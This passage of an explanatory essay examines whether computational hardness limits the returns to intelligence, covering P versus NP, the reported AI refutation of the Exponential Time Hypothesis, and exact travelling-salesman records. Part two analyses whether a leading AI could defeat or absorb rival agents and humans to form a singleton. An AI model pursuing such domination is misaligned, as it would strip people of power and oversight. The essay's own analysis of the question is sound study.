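# Computational Complexity, the Returns to Intelligence, and Whether Many Intelligences Persist

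## What does it mean for a problem to be hard, and what is said to follow?

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem, and how fast those needs grow as the problem gets bigger. For thousands of practical problems, including routing, scheduling and packing, every known method that guarantees an exact answer takes so much longer as the problem grows that a computer a thousand times faster can handle only slightly larger cases.

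Several writers have applied this fact to debates about artificial intelligence. They argue that a mind far more intelligent than a human's would face the same limits as everyone else, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Some conclude from this that no single system will dominate and that many distinct intelligences, perhaps including human ones, will last. A reader can accept the argument's opening mathematical steps and reject its conclusion, which is closer to politics, or the reverse.

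### Running time as a function of size

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can follow. Complexity theorists describe how many steps it takes as a function of $n$, the size of the input, such as the number of names on a list, cities on a tour or variables in a formula. Sorting a list takes about $n \log n$ steps with a good method. Comparing every item on the list with every other takes about $n^2$. Trying every setting of $n$ on-off switches takes $2^n$, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings.

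A machine that performs a billion steps a second can compare every pair of items on a list of about 32,000 in one second, or about 180 million in a year. The same machine can try every setting of about 30 switches in one second, or about 55 switches in a year.

A running time is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, and exponential if each added element multiplies it by a constant factor. Theorists leave out constants such as the speed of the chip or the neatness of the code, because the growth rate swamps them once $n$ is large enough. (How large that is can matter a great deal in practice, and the classification is silent on it.)

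Suppose an agent gets 1,000 times more computation. If the running time for a problem of size $n$ is $n^k$, the largest size the agent can manage rises by a factor of $1000^{1/k}$. If the running time is $c^n$, the largest size rises by $\log_c 1000$, whatever it was before.

| Running time | Manageable size with 1,000 times more computation | Gain over size 100 |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 100,000 | 1,000 times larger |
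| $n^2$ | about 3,160 | about 32 times larger |
| $n^3$ | 1,000 | 10 times larger |
| $1.3^n$ | about 126 | about 26 more elements |
| $2^n$ | about 110 | about 10 more elements |

Another thousandfold increase would take the $n^3$ problem from 1,000 to 10,000, and the $2^n$ problem from about 110 to about 120. The base of the exponential matters too. With a base of 1.3, the same increase in computation allows more than two and a half times as many extra elements as with a base of 2. The table compares only growth rates. Running $2^{100}$ steps is infeasible, because it would take the billion-step machine about 40 trillion years.

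### P, NP and NP-hard

Two problems will serve as examples. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each containing three variables, some of them perhaps negated. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ assignments to try. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes an algorithm from 1985 that is always faster than this exhaustive search, though its running time is still exponential, growing as $\varphi^n$, where $\varphi$ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. With only two variables per clause, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

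The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities. The crudest method tries every order, which takes $n!$ steps (the product of all the whole numbers up to $n$). *6.6 Intractability*, a chapter on a Princeton textbook's website, calculates that if every electron in the universe were a supercomputer running for the universe's whole lifetime, together they would complete only a tiny fraction of the work for 1,000 cities this way. The best exact methods take roughly $2^n$ steps, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. For 20 cities that is on the order of a million steps instead of 2.4 quintillion, but the number still grows exponentially as cities are added.

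P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because it is easy to check whether a given assignment makes every clause true. The travelling salesman problem is also in NP when it is phrased as "is there a tour shorter than 5,000 kilometres?", because checking a proposed tour only requires adding up its distances. But nobody knows a quick way to check that a tour is the shortest possible.

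Theorists can translate any problem in NP into a 3-SAT formula, with only polynomial growth in size, so that an answer to the formula gives an answer to the original problem. A fast method for 3-SAT would therefore be a fast method for everything in NP. A problem with this property is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, and one that also belongs to NP is NP-complete. The shortest-tour problem is NP-hard. Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Such translations link tens of thousands of problems, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

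Whether P equals NP remains open, though Fortnow, like most theorists, believes the two differ. A stronger 1999 conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and a parallel proof from OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Fortnow also warns that the formal answer may not settle what is practical. P could equal NP only through an algorithm too slow to use, or P could differ from NP while existing software handles the cases people care about.

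The second possibility is open because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, the computation needed for the hardest inputs of a given size. The average case, the expected computation over a stated distribution of inputs, can be far lower. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 forum essay, explains how narrow the formal statement is. If P differs from NP, no deterministic algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, even if a superintelligence designs it. A solver may still be able to exploit regularities in a particular instance, settle for an approximate answer, or find a way of not needing the answer.

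### Returns, and who ends up with power

Returns to intelligence are how much more an agent achieves when its cognitive ability, or the computation behind it, increases. Returns diminish when each additional unit of input adds less output than the one before, though total output may still grow without limit.

By that definition, diminishing returns are common, even for problems much easier than NP-hard ones. If output is the size of the problem an agent can solve, returns already diminish in the $n^2$ row of the table, where a thousandfold increase in computation increases that size only 32-fold. They diminish much faster in the exponential rows, where size grows with the logarithm of computation.

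A claim of "low returns" is unclear until it specifies the output, because the choice of output and scale can change the conclusion. An agent that searches $2^n$ possibilities can search twice as many with twice the computation, but this raises $n$ by only one. Its returns are therefore constant if the output is the number of possibilities searched, and logarithmic if the output is $n$. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, makes a similar point about growth over time in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), where he notes that growth in intelligence that looks exponential on one scale is linear on a logarithmic one. Neither problem size nor the number of possibilities searched measures money, scientific discovery or military power.

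The argument's conclusion concerns how power is distributed. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency may consist of many minds, or many copies of one mind, so counting minds does not settle whether a singleton exists. A multipolar world is a lasting situation in which several independent agents hold comparable power.

### Part one: from hard problems to small consequences

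The argument developed as a reply to a bolder one, which the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. He wrote that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Writers came to call this event the singularity, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted it for about 2045.

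Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near* with the "complexity brake". Allen and Greaves (2011) hold that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more elaborate their theories become. In their view, this slows progress in understanding cognition, and therefore progress towards the software that a singularity would require. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by a group that studies AI forecasting, applies the brake to two separate routes, understanding the brain and building its equivalent from scratch. "Complexity" here means the intricacy of the subject rather than running time, so the brake would operate even if P equalled NP.

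Three years later, the novelist Ramez Naam made an argument from running time in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He writes that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly", and gives chemistry as his example. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, but the field is still hard. An exact model requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which is intractable beyond a few electrons, and the running time of even the fastest and crudest approximations grows as $n^2$. Naam then supposes that designing a mind is a problem of this kind, and calculates that each generation of self-improving machines would bring a smaller improvement than the last. Edward Felten, a computer scientist writing for CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, likewise finds it very plausible that machine design will show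 the diminishing returns seen in chess.

Walsh gives the argument in its most general form. Even exponential improvement in computers, he writes, cannot keep up with problems whose computational demands grow faster still, and no improvement helps with undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve in every case. He grants that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case and that AI relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. But heuristics have limits too, and he expects some classes of problem to be beyond even a superhuman intelligence that accepts approximate answers. In the same paper, he put superhuman AI only 30 or 40 years away, but he doubted that runaway growth in intelligence would follow.

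Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI* (2018) that because some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, people who can push back that boundary will still have work. Keith Adams, who was involved in starting Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, uses hardness to argue against fear of superintelligence. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), Adams points out that hardness has a definition from which theorems can be proved, while intelligence does not, and that results about hardness hold however clever the solver is. Hard problems limit people on all sides, so in Adams's view they will limit a superintelligence too. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, a forum essay, makes a milder claim.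 It gives wedding seating plans and suitcase packing as examples of NP-hard problems, and concludes only that readers should expect "good enough" answers from AI where perfect ones would take too much computation.

These writers differ in what they mean by complexity and in what they want to show, and none of them sets out every step. The fullest statement of the reasoning comes from an opponent. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, fills in the gaps and arrives at eight steps, which run roughly as follows:

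1. Most of what an intelligent agent has to do, from planning routes to proving theorems and training neural networks, falls into difficult complexity classes such as NP-hard.
2. Agents can solve problems in those classes only at small sizes.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger cases than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger case earns only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference even in the long run.
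6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will have only small long-run consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together have small consequences.
8. So the arrival of AIs as intelligent agents will change little in the long run.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but rejects the premises, calling each of the first five questionable or false. The novelist William Hertling (2014), in an early reply to Naam titled *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several poorly known quantities.

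Each step can fail for a different reason. The claim that most tasks are hard depends on how the tasks are described. Finding the shortest tour through any set of cities is NP-hard, but a delivery firm only has to plan routes on one city's streets and will accept a route slightly longer than the shortest. An agent can also change the task. Gwern's example is a warehouse robot that drives worse than a person until somebody puts barcode tags on the floor, after which it can always determine its position. The claim that only small cases are solvable has to be judged against the sizes that come up in practice, since a limit of 10,000 stops doesn't affect a firm that makes 200.

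The step to "slightly larger cases" assumes that the best agent is the same solver with somewhat more computation. But agents may differ by factors of millions in speed and memory, and also in method, which the table holds fixed. An agent that knows only exhaustive search and can run $2^{100}$ steps can solve 3-SAT with 100 variables. With the 1985 algorithm, the same number of steps is enough for about 144 variables (ignoring polynomial factors). Gaining those 44 variables through hardware alone would take about 18 trillion times more computation. If greater intelligence mainly means finding better algorithms, the table understates its benefits. But better algorithms may themselves get harder to find, which is close to what Allen and Greaves had in mind. The theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, adds that machines could overtake people without solving NP-hard problems efficiently,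 because they would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than the ones humans evolved.

The rest of the argument goes beyond complexity theory, since no theorem connects the size of a solved problem to the reward for solving it. If the reward is proportional to size, a small gain in size brings a small gain in reward. If the reward goes to whoever comes first, as in a horse race, a fraction of a second can be worth the whole prize. The claim about the long run would fail if small rewards compound. An investor who starts with the same amount as a rival but earns one percentage point more each year has more than two and a half times the rival's money after a century. Small effects also add up to a small total only if there are not too many of them, and software is cheap to copy. A million systems, each no better than a competent engineer, could change an economy without any of them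 solving a larger problem than engineers solve now.

### Part two: from small consequences to many lasting intelligences

Gwern's reconstruction ends with the conclusion that AI will change little, and contains nothing on how many independent agents there will be. Concluding that there will be several requires further premises. If extra ability brings little advantage, the most capable agent will have only a small lead. An agent with a small lead cannot defeat, absorb or outgrow the others, so the world remains multipolar, with power divided among several agents. Some would add that humans will be among them.

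Few of the people who advance part one go on to argue for plurality, though the AI researcher Beren Millidge does. Naam comes near it when he writes that the first smarter-than-human mind "won't take over the world", but for a different reason. He thinks it won't because it would still be no match for the tens or hundreds of thousands of people whose combined work produced it and the hardware it runs on. Adams suggests something similar when he describes AIs as constrained just as people are, though one constrained agent could still be in charge of the others.

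The inference from low returns to a small lead assumes that the agents have roughly similar resources. Diminishing returns describe how much an agent gains from one more unit of computation, not how many units it has. An agent with a trillion times more computation than its nearest rival can handle 40 more elements on a $2^n$ problem and a case a million times larger on an $n^2$ problem. Whether 40 elements is a small lead depends on how valuable it is to solve the larger cases.

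A small lead also does not guarantee a small effect on the distribution of power. A firm that is slightly cheaper than every competitor may take most of the market, and an army that wins each battle narrowly may still win the war. Defenders may also have the advantage, or the weaker parties may combine against the leader, and then even a large lead would not be enough. The growth rate of 3-SAT has little bearing on these questions, which are about conflict and trade.

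A singleton could also form even if no one is much more intelligent than anyone else. States or AI systems might merge or sign an agreement with a central enforcer, or one owner might run most of the world's AI systems. In each case, one agency could make the final decisions even if the world contained an enormous number of minds. And the world could be multipolar despite very high returns to intelligence, if several agents improve at about the same pace and keep one another in check. So refuting part one removes a reason to expect plurality but does not show that a singleton will form.

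The place of human beings also depends on the assumption that people are close to the leaders in ability. Diminishing returns might leave the AI systems bunched together, able to solve some $2^n$ problem at sizes 118, 119 and 120, while people can solve it only up to size 80. Even if people reached 117, their place would also depend on the resources they need, since a person needs food, sleep and about twenty years of upbringing, while a finished program needs only an available machine.

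## Is exponential difficulty proved?

A running time such as $2^n$ describes one method, exhaustive search, and somebody may find a faster one. To show that no amount of intelligence would help, a theorist needs a lower bound, which is a proof that every possible algorithm for a problem, including those nobody has thought of, takes at least a certain number of steps. Theorists have proved exponential lower bounds for some problems, but have only conjectured them for 3-SAT, the travelling salesman problem and the other NP-complete problems. In October 2026, AI models refuted one of the most widely used of these conjectures.

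### Problems that provably take exponential time

The main tool is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, it states that computers given appreciably more time can solve problems they otherwise could not. Some problems can be solved in $n^3$ steps but not in $n^2$, and some can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time.

The proof uses self-reference. It concerns a question about any program whose text is $n$ characters long: given its own text as input, does the program answer "no" within $2^n$ steps? Running the program for $2^n$ steps settles the question, but takes somewhat more than $2^n$ steps in all. Suppose a faster program, D, always answers the question correctly in fewer than $2^n$ steps, and D is given its own text. If D answers "yes", it is wrong, because "yes" is correct only for programs that answer "no".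 If D answers "no", it is also wrong, because it has just answered "no" within the time limit. So D cannot exist.

That question is artificial, but theorists have extended the result to more natural ones, including one about chess. Ordinary chess has a single board size, so growth rates do not apply to it. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein instead asked whether White can force a win from a given position on an $n \times n$ board, with more pieces on larger boards and no rule that ends long games in a draw. They showed how to translate any question that a computer can settle in exponential time into such a position, with only polynomial growth in size. A polynomial-time method for this version of chess would therefore answer the self-reference question in polynomial time, which is impossible.

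Some problems take more than exponential time. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that deciding whether a statement about whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is true can take at least $2^{2^{cn}}$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the statement and $c$ is a positive constant.

For problems like these, the claim that every agent can solve only small cases is a theorem, and it applies to a superintelligence as much as to anyone. (The theorem concerns perfect play, though. To win a game of chess on a very large board, an agent only has to play better than its opponent.)

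### P versus NP is still open

Every problem in P is also in NP, and exhaustive search solves every problem in NP in exponential time. Theorists write this as $\text{P} \subseteq \text{NP} \subseteq \text{EXP}$, where EXP is the class of problems with exponential-time algorithms. The time hierarchy theorem shows that P and EXP differ. So P differs from NP, NP differs from EXP, or both, but nobody has proved which.

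That was still the position in early December 2026. 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time "as far as anyone knows", as Cook put it after the October refutation. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed why self-reference alone cannot settle the question. They imagined computers with an extra device that instantly answers questions of some fixed kind. The self-reference argument works for these computers exactly as it does for ordinary ones. But P equals NP with some devices and not with others, so an argument that works for every device cannot determine whether P equals NP for ordinary computers.

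Theorists have made more progress on an algebraic version of the question, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. It concerns arithmetic circuits, which compute a polynomial from its variables by adding and multiplying. The class VP contains families of polynomials, one for each size $n$, whose degree and smallest circuit size both grow only polynomially with $n$. The class VNP contains the families one gets by summing each polynomial in a VP family over every 0-or-1 setting of some of its variables. That sum can have exponentially many terms, much as an exhaustive search has exponentially many cases.

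The standard example uses a square table with a row for each of $n$ workers and a column for each of $n$ jobs. An entry is 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 if not. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no column used twice, gives a product of the chosen entries. The permanent of the table is the sum of all $n!$ such products, which here is the number of ways to fill every job with a qualified worker. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. The minus signs allow so much cancellation that a textbook method computes the determinant in about $n^3$ steps. The permanent has no minus signs, and Valiant showed that it is as hard as anything in VNP. VP and VNP are therefore equal only if the permanent has circuits of polynomial size.

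Lower bounds for the permanent were weak for a long time. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a bound that is still polynomial, of order $n^4/\log n$, for arithmetic formulas, which are circuits that may use each intermediate result only once. In November 2026, proofs appeared that VP and VNP differ, which means that the number of additions and multiplications the permanent requires eventually exceeds every polynomial.

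These proofs do not show that P differs from NP, because an arithmetic circuit is more limited than a computer. It can only add and multiply, and it must give the right answer whatever numbers go in. A program can also read individual digits, compare numbers and use the results to choose its next step, so a problem might have a fast program but no small circuit. Peter Bürgisser showed in 2000, assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, that if VP equalled VNP then every problem in NP would have polynomial-size logic circuits, which is very nearly P = NP. Concluding that P differs from NP because VP differs from VNP would require the converse, which is not known. The November proofs therefore rule out proving P = NP by showing that VP equals VNP, but they do not rule out proving it in other ways.

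### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis was for

A proof that P differs from NP would rule out polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT, but it would not prove that 3-SAT takes exponential time. An algorithm could still take $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, which is subexponential, meaning that it grows more slowly than any exponential, though faster than every polynomial. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger claim, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), to rule out such algorithms. *Computational Complexity* defines ETH as the claim that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT requires time $2^{cn}$.

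The strong version, SETH, concerns $k$-SAT, in which clauses contain up to $k$ variables. It is the hypothesis that the best possible running time gets arbitrarily close to that of exhaustive search as $k$ grows. Under SETH, for every $\epsilon > 0$ there is some $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in time $2^{(1-\epsilon)n}$.

Researchers used these hypotheses to show that other problems were hard too. Suppose a 3-SAT formula can be translated into a network of about the same size that contains a large clique (a set of points all linked to one another) exactly when the formula has a solution. A subexponential method for finding large cliques would then give a subexponential method for 3-SAT, contradicting ETH. So if ETH is true, finding the largest clique among $n$ points takes exponential time. ETH also limits how quickly an algorithm can find a clique of a fixed size $k$. Trying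 every group of $k$ points takes about $n^k$ steps, and under ETH no algorithm can reduce that exponent to one that grows more slowly than $k$.

SETH implies limits even for problems in P. One such problem is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. The standard method takes about $n^2$ steps for texts of length $n$, and Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that if SETH is true, no method can do it in $n^{1.99}$ steps. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of published lower bounds that relied on ETH at "hundreds if not thousands".

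ETH would also have been very useful to anyone arguing that intelligence has low returns. Even if P differs from NP, a clever new algorithm might still make much larger cases manageable. But under ETH, 1,000 times more computation raises the limit on $n$ by at most about $10/c$ variables, whoever designs the algorithm.

### How two AI systems refuted it

An internal research version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the core of a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT on 16 October 2026. According to Anthropic, it worked without human input, producing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and company researchers then helped it improve the presentation. OpenAI's manuscript, also the work of an internal model, is dated 17 October. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which describes such manuscripts as "a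 form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. Impagliazzo, Paturi and the theorist Ryan Williams agreed to study the proof.

Both algorithms count all the satisfying assignments, although refuting ETH only requires deciding whether one exists. OpenAI's algorithm handles clauses of any fixed length. Refuting ETH also refutes SETH, because SETH implies ETH.

Within a day, Shiva Kintali had posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof. Its abstract, which Cook quotes, lists four ingredients: "sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement, and rational interpolation". Sparsification is an older technique that Impagliazzo and Paturi developed with Francis Zane. It replaces a formula with a collection of simpler ones, each with a number of clauses at most proportional to its number of variables. The next step limits how many clauses each variable occurs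 in. This leaves a sparse network of variables and clauses, and the number of satisfying assignments is an enormous sum of products over that network. The last two steps evaluate the sum without computing each term separately. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) reaches the same refutation by a different construction that uses tensors, arrays of numbers that generalise matrices.

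Kintali's theorem shows clearly why ETH fails. For every $\epsilon > 0$, however small, there is an algorithm that solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses in

$$C_\epsilon\,(n+m+1)^{c_\epsilon}\,2^{\epsilon n}$$

steps. Whatever constant $c$ a defender of ETH proposes, one can choose an $\epsilon$ smaller than $c$, and the algorithm will beat $2^{cn}$ once $n$ is large enough. But $C_\epsilon$ and $c_\epsilon$ can be as large as they like, so "large enough" may be very large.

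OpenAI's own bound is more explicit. Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time is

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ approaches zero, which makes the growth subexponential, but it does so extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the fraction equals 1 when $n$ is 65,536 and falls to one half when $n$ is $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. At that size, 1,000 times more computation would allow about 20 more variables, compared with 10 more for exhaustive search.

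Both labs checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, with $(\log\log n)^2$ in place of $\log\log n$. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, it also limits the algorithm's memory to a polynomial amount. The weaker bound is still subexponential, so it also refutes ETH. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its authors intended, so a person has to read it. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien read OpenAI's statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result.

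The refutation extends well beyond 3-SAT. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that if a simple kind of computer, the multitape Turing machine, can check a proposed solution to some problem in $T$ steps, then such a machine can also find out whether a solution exists in time

$$2^{O(T(\log\log T)^3/\sqrt{\log T})},$$

which is less than exponential in $T$. Other new algorithms have refuted two related conjectures, about cliques and "hypercliques". In the second problem, the links join groups of $r$ points instead of pairs, with $r$ at least 3, and the task is to find $k$ points among $q$ such that every $r$ of them form a linked group. Theorists had conjectured that this takes about $q^k$ steps, as many as checking every set of $k$ points. As *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* describes, an algorithm by Fischer reduces the exponent by a constant fraction.

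None of this makes it easy to solve the hundreds of problems whose lower bounds relied on ETH. The translations turn 3-SAT into those problems, so a faster method for 3-SAT does not provide one for, say, edit distance. It only removes the reason to think that none exists.

### What subexponential growth is worth

Some subexponential algorithms would help a great deal. Suppose a problem takes $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps and the largest $n$ an agent can handle is 10,000, which takes $2^{100}$ steps. With 1,000 times more computation, the exponent can rise to about 110, so $n$ can rise to about $110^2$, or 12,100. That is a gain of roughly 2,100 elements, compared with about 10 for an algorithm that takes $2^n$ steps. A second thousandfold increase would bring $n$ to about 14,400, a slightly larger gain than the first.

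The running time of OpenAI's algorithm is far above $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, and at realistic sizes the algorithm performs worse than its growth rate suggests. When an input is too small for the new technique to work, the algorithm tries every assignment. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the manuscript's parameters to calculate how large an input must be for the technique to work. The version in the main text needs $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. The version in an appendix, which attains the bound given above, is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so on any formula that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm tries every assignment and is slower than the algorithm from 1985.

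Anthropic's algorithm has the same drawback. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that, by the company's own analysis, it overtakes exhaustive search only above $10^{10000}$ variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) lowered that threshold before the end of October, and *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) examined OpenAI's in November. First versions of an algorithm are often inefficient, and later ones may be much better. But the two labs' algorithms, as published, overturned a central assumption of complexity theory without enabling anyone to solve larger formulas than before.

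### What can replace ETH

Brunner and colleagues have already proposed a substitute, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt (1990). They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\epsilon}}$, for any constant $\epsilon > 0$. An algorithm taking $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps would refute this hypothesis (take $\epsilon = 1/2$). OpenAI's algorithm does not, because its exponent is smaller than $n$ by a factor of only about $\sqrt{\log n}$, and every fixed positive power of $n$ eventually outgrows $\sqrt{\log n}$. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, most of the old lower bounds survive in a weaker form.

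The argument for low returns, that a superintelligence could solve only slightly larger formulas, would also be almost as strong if it relied on the Satisfiability Hypothesis instead of ETH. Even with a running time of $2^{n^{0.99}}$, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out, an agent at $n = 10{,}000$ could add only about 11 variables with 1,000 times more computation, instead of 10.

They would still be relying on a conjecture. The Satisfiability Hypothesis has gone unrefuted since 1990, but ETH had gone unrefuted for 27 years, and a large literature depended on it, when an AI model refuted it without human help. Human theorists' failure to refute a conjecture for decades is therefore weak evidence that a more capable mind would also fail. The lower bound for generalised chess, by contrast, has been proved.

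## Which practical problems stay hard?

Engineers solve satisfiability problems every day. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) report that modern solvers, the programs that look for satisfying assignments, can handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses. Trying every assignment of a million variables would take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ steps. The solvers don't use the algorithms that refuted ETH, which are useless at such sizes. A worst-case bound has to hold for every possible formula, and only a tiny, unusual fraction of those come from checking a circuit design or installing compatible software packages.

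Gwern lists several ways around worst-case hardness. Each works on some problems and fails on others, and the failures are the best evidence that extra intelligence would help little. Other questions stay unanswerable because the necessary information is missing, and no amount of computation can replace it.

### Typical inputs

Linear programming is the task of finding the best mix of quantities, such as the products a factory should make, when the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums. The simplex algorithm, which dates from 1947, starts at one corner of the set of allowed mixes and moves to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed examples with $2^n$ corners on which the algorithm visits every one. Companies kept using it because it was fast on their problems. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation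 in 2001. Real data contains slight random errors, and they showed that slight random changes to the numbers in the bad examples bring the expected running time of one version of the algorithm down to a polynomial.

Protein folding is another case where the worst inputs rarely turn up. Naam counted some versions of it among the exponentially hard problems, and theorists have proved that finding a chain's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models. But a protein that took billions of years to find its shape would be no use to a cell, so the proteins that evolved mostly fold quickly. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the structures in a blind test to within about the width of an atom. It learned from known structures instead of searching through all the possible shapes.

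The travelling salesman problem has the longest record of exact solutions. Researchers solved a 49-city problem in 1954 and an 85,900-point problem in 2006, according to the University of Waterloo. The larger problem came from chip design at Bell Laboratories, according to the university's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. In 2025 a team based mainly at Waterloo and at Roskilde University in Denmark found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes this as the largest problem on a real road map that anyone has solved exactly. The bar problem has about $2 \times 10^{367{,}308}$ possible tours.

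The team uses one program to find a good tour and another to prove, without examining every tour, that none is shorter. The proof begins with an easier problem, in which the salesman may split himself and, for example, send half along each of two roads. The main rule is that the fractions on the roads meeting at each stop must add up to two, one for arriving and one for leaving. Linear programming finds the shortest solution to this easier problem. Every real tour also obeys the easier problem's rules, so no real tour can be shorter than that solution.

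The team then adds rules that all real tours obey but the current fractional solution breaks. For example, the fractions on the roads connecting any group of stops to the rest must add up to at least two, since the salesman has to get in and out. Each new rule can raise the lower bound. When new rules stop helping, the program divides the remaining tours into those that use a particular road and those that do not, and treats each set the same way. The proof is complete when the lower bound reaches the length of the best known tour.

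Finding the tour took much less time than proving that it was the shortest. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde had a tour within 0.1% of the shortest an hour after he received the data, and he found the shortest tour the next day. The proof took until March and brought the total to about 44 years of processor time. In 2018, the team had needed 250 years for a much smaller problem, a tour of 49,687 British pubs. The Korean problem took less because the team had since changed its methods, so the search split into about 2,000 subproblems instead of more than 550,000. The team wonders, though, whether it was just lucky with the Korean map.

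Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The University of Waterloo's *hyg109399* describes the shortest possible tour of 109,399 stars, more points than in the chip problem or the Korean one. Finding the tour took less than 130 days of processor time, and the researchers who solved it consider the British pubs problem much harder.

### Nearly perfect answers

Problems with millions of stops are manageable if the tour can be slightly longer than the shortest possible one. The star tours in the table come from the University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs*, and the tour of the world's towns and villages comes from the university's *World TSP*.

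| Stops on the tour | Number | Longest the tour can be, compared with the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Bars in South Korea | 81,998 | equal |
| Stars, small catalogue | 109,399 | equal |
| Towns and villages of the world | 1,904,711 | 0.0471% longer |
| Stars, medium catalogue | 2,079,471 | 0.00074% longer |
| Stars, large catalogue | 1,331,906,450 | 0.38% longer |

The University of Waterloo's *gaia2079471* compares the guarantee for two million stars to knowing that a drive from New York to Los Angeles is within half a city block of the shortest. The guarantee for 1.33 billion stars is looser mainly because the lower bound is weak. According to the University of Waterloo's *Gaia DR2*, that tour is probably much closer to the shortest than the guaranteed 0.38%.

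The world tour shows diminishing returns. Gwern's essay gives the gap between the best known tour and the lower bound as 0.0474% in 2007. Yuichi Nagata set the latest record in October 2025, with a tour of 7.5 million kilometres that is only 44 metres shorter than the previous best. Since June 2003, researchers have shortened the best known tour by less than 0.04%. A superintelligence could not shorten it by even 0.05% more, because the tour would then be shorter than the lower bound allows. The conclusion that a far better mind would achieve only slightly more is correct here, because existing software has already found a nearly optimal tour.

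Everyday problems are often easier still. Packing a suitcase can be solved approximately with a method Oscar Ibarra and Chul Kim published in 1975. It comes within any chosen percentage of the best selection, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of items and the accuracy. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* uses suitcase packing as an example, but its warning that the work can grow exponentially as the standard for "good enough" rises does not apply there. The essay also gives the example of planning eight errands around town. There are 40,320 possible orders, and a laptop can check them all in a fraction of a second.

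### Randomness, specialists and changed problems

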